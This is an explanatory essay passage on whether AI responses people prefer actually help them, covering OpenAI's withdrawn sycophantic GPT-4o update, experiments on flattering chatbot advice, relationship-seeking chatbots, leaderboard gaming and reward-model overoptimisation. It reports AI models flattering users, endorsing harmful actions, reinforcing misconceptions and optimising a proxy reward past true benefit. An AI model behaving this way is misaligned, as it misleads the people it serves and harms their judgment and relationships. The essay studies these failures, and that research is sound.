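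But the glasses patients accept may not be the best ones for them. Beesley and colleagues judged 40% of the prescription-related rechecks unsatisfactory, for example because the new prescription did not address the patient's symptoms. Yet 29 patients with unsatisfactory rechecks said on the phone that they were happy. The practice made these courtesy calls itself, which may have discouraged complaints. The patients may also have accepted poor lenses, as some participants in Humes and colleagues' study accepted placebo hearing aids.

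An optometrist can check whether new glasses improve a patient's sight by measuring how well the patient reads the letter chart with the old pair and with the new one. Beesley and colleagues examined 217 case records from the practice that contributed most of the forms. In 28% of them, no optometrist had recorded the patient's acuity without glasses or with the old pair at either the first examination or the recheck, so the records could not show whether the new lenses had improved the patient's sight.

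## Whether AI responses that people prefer serve them better

An optometrist can check a preferred lens against the letter chart, but chatbot developers rarely have a similar test. A user reads some advice about a quarrel or a job offer and presses a thumbs-up button, and the developer never learns how things turned out. To find out whether preferred responses help, researchers have to measure outcomes as well as how much people liked the responses, as Humes and colleagues did with real and placebo hearing aids.

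### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving users an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

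OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

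Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experts chat with each new model. Some of them felt that this one was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and launched the update.

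OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced it that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the older version. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. The A/B test may have missed it because people tire of flattery only after repeated replies, or because the test included too few of the people who objected. OpenAI did not publish the test's size or results, and it called its explanation an early assessment. To find out how much the ratings contributed, it would have to train the same update without them.

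In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before launches, take hands-on testing more seriously and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs-up, but it still measures how much people like the responses. Many of Humes and colleagues' placebo users wanted to keep their hearing aids even after six weeks.

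### Flattering advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how much people liked AI responses and a possible harm. They first tested how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

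In the main experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took their side and the other did not. Afterwards, the participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Question | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|
| How right were you? | +1.03 points |
| How willing are you to apologise or make amends? | −0.49 |
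| How good were the responses? | +0.46 |
| How likely are you to use this chatbot again? | +0.61 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to repair the relationship. The effects on people's judgment were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged them at fault. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

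The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows, however, that the critical chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, while the other was instructed to treat them as reasonable and morally acceptable. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral responses as agreement. Without one, the difference between the groups could mean that flattery made people stubborn, that criticism made them apologetic, or both. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some people in the critical group may have become willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

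Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot. It presented several perspectives, and a second AI step removed any affirming language from its replies. In a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Blame differs from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism may have produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

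Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the agreeable chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only the choices would see a clear preference for the agreeable chatbot and would not know that better advice had little to do with it.

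### Several weeks with the same chatbot

A single conversation, like a single visit to the audiologist, may not show longer-term effects, so researchers have also run trials that last for weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering. The agreeable group rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, the measure was exploratory, and the agreeable group spent no less time with other people. But the agreeable group rated their chatbot as more helpful and more understanding throughout the trial, so asking for their opinion of it after three weeks would not have revealed a problem.

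In another trial, the appeal did fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a personal relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or talking about themselves. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

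After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but after the twentieth the difference was 4 points. A developer who asked only after the first conversation would have chosen the same version but overestimated its lead almost threefold. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and using them for a month did not improve emotional or social health. Yet people became more attached to them and reported more sadness when the conversations ended.

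Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which they see as a sign of dependency. That percentage means little by itself, because a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if each person's wanting and liking had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between chatbot versions is better evidence. With relationship-seeking AI, about one more person in every 23 showed the pattern.

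*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) included a control closer to a placebo. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Well-being was the same in both groups. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

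A developer who counted how many people followed the advice, or asked whether it had helped, would therefore have seen success in both groups. The personal advice may still have been useful, since someone who booked a medical appointment may have benefited without feeling happier three weeks later. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped, or neither.

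### Tasks with a result that someone can check

Programming allows a more direct test because researchers can measure how much working code people produce. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers work with one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat. Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance.

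Those models are now old, but people can still misjudge the help they receive. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked novices to debug machine-learning programs with a chatbot. When the chatbot was highly sycophantic, they relied on it too much and did poorly, because it reinforced their misconceptions. Most said they had not noticed the sycophancy. Experienced programmers might have caught the errors.

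*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first measured how often each version still gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of 5. Another 198 people each wrote two complaint emails and revised them using a chatbot's feedback, and an AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5.

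| Version | Correct under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version | Average improvement in the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 60% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People were least satisfied with the chatbot version that best resisted pressure, yet the emails improved by similar amounts with all four versions. The satisfaction ratings and the email scores came from different people doing different tasks, so the study cannot show that anyone preferred the help that served them worse. It could also have missed a meaningful difference in the emails. The accurate version could plausibly have led to final scores anywhere from 0.13 lower to 0.18 higher than the version without special instructions, and the average improvement was only 0.30. Naveed and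 Fain add that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy, so users may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or what to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none at all, and then decided.

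The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their leaning, and the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. People in this experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and it moderated their choices less.

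These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies covered different situations and compared different amounts of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could supply facts and arguments that people had overlooked, whereas a chatbot asked about a quarrel has only the user's account. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeable chatbot to a neutral one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately relationship-seeking AI was the most appealing, and the strongest version put people off. Users seem to like some flattery and dislike a lot of it, and ordinary chatbots may already give close to the amount they like best.

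### Leaderboards built on votes

Developers also use preferences to compare their finished models with competitors' models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it and the visitor votes for the more helpful answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the questions are varied because visitors write their own, but that developers can tune their models to the topics and formats popular on the site.

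The leaderboard's voters are people who choose to visit, and they ask whatever they like. They can vote as soon as they have read the answers, before they have run the code, sent the email or followed the advice. The votes are like choices made at a hearing-aid fitting with no follow-up appointment.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised a different objection. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions raises the best score, even when the versions are identical or nearly so.

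On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a gain that large. If ten identical models each receive 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, the luckiest will score about 10 points too high on average, or about 31 points with 300 votes each. For the best of ten versions to score 100 points above average, how much voters like them would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points.

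The site can easily correct for luck by scoring the chosen version only on new votes, but the company would still benefit from having ten versions to choose from. It could argue that it released the version people liked best. That is reasonable if readers want to know which model people like, but the score may mislead readers who want to know which will help them most, because the company may have selected for flattery along with other qualities.

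### How training enlarges a small bias

Choosing the best of ten versions is a mild form of the selection that happens in RLHF. A hearing-aid search ends after a few dozen comparisons, and the patient hears the final setting before going home. If the patient has a slight bias towards louder sound, the search may end a few decibels too high. RLHF training takes a very large number of small steps, and raters don't see most of the responses produced along the way.

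Suppose raters choose an answer 52% of the time when it is one notch more agreeable than an otherwise equal one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each notch adds a hardly noticeable ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08 to an answer's score. But if the reward model has learned that every notch adds 0.08, an answer ten notches more agreeable gains 0.8, and the model predicts that it would win 69% of the time. Training therefore keeps making the chatbot more agreeable. Real raters might find such an answer unbearable, but the reward model's training data included no answers that agreeable, so its prediction would not reflect their dislike.

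Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which let them look up the true score of any response. Other reward models, the proxies, learned from the gold model's choices, and Gao and colleagues then optimised chatbots against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

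R = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the curve gives these values:

| Drift, d | True score, R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
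| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The chatbot performs best when d is 2.7. At 7.4 it is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. A developer who sees only the proxy score would not notice the peak. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

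*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and similar methods, which fit the same curve even though they train no reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias added the number of comparisons to the scaling law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both when they trained the chatbot and when they picked the best of several responses.

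More comparisons can make a reward model more accurate, so developers can optimise against it for longer before performance suffers. However, these experiments measure only how far a chatbot drifts from what the raters prefer. The gold model stands in for the raters, so if it scores flattery highly, flattery counts as a real improvement. In fresh comparisons, raters would reject an answer that is far too agreeable, but the comparisons would not expose the moderately agreeable advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because people preferred it.

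### Why developers still rely on preferences

Preference training has made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI's InstructGPT project trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on demonstrations and raters' choices, and raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The trained models also gave truthful answers more often. OpenAI says a thumbs-down from a user usually means something went wrong, so users' ratings are informative too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy despite its sycophancy. The harms in these studies are mostly small effects on average users, and none of the studies shows that people would be better off with a chatbot that had no preference training.

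Outcomes are also much harder to collect than preferences, which a rater can give in seconds or minutes. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots leaves people more satisfied with their social lives, and the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. The developer would need about 390 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person had 12 conversations over three weeks, it would take about 9,400 conversations to learn which chatbot did better on this one measure. For comparison, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

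Even then, the developer would not know which responses made the difference, so the result would be a poor training signal. About 16% of the chatbot users in the trial did not complete all their sessions, although Ibrahim and colleagues paid them. Ordinary users have less reason to report back, and those who stopped using a chatbot because it gave them bad advice may be the least likely to do so.

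Privacy is a further obstacle. To learn whether someone apologised to a friend, a developer has to ask, or search the person's later conversations for clues. The participants in these trials had agreed to answer such questions, but most users have not. Coding help is easier to evaluate, since a developer can often test within seconds whether a program works. The outcomes of personal advice are slow to appear, private and hard to score. Flattery is also a particular concern in such advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of real conversations with its chatbot Claude, in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.
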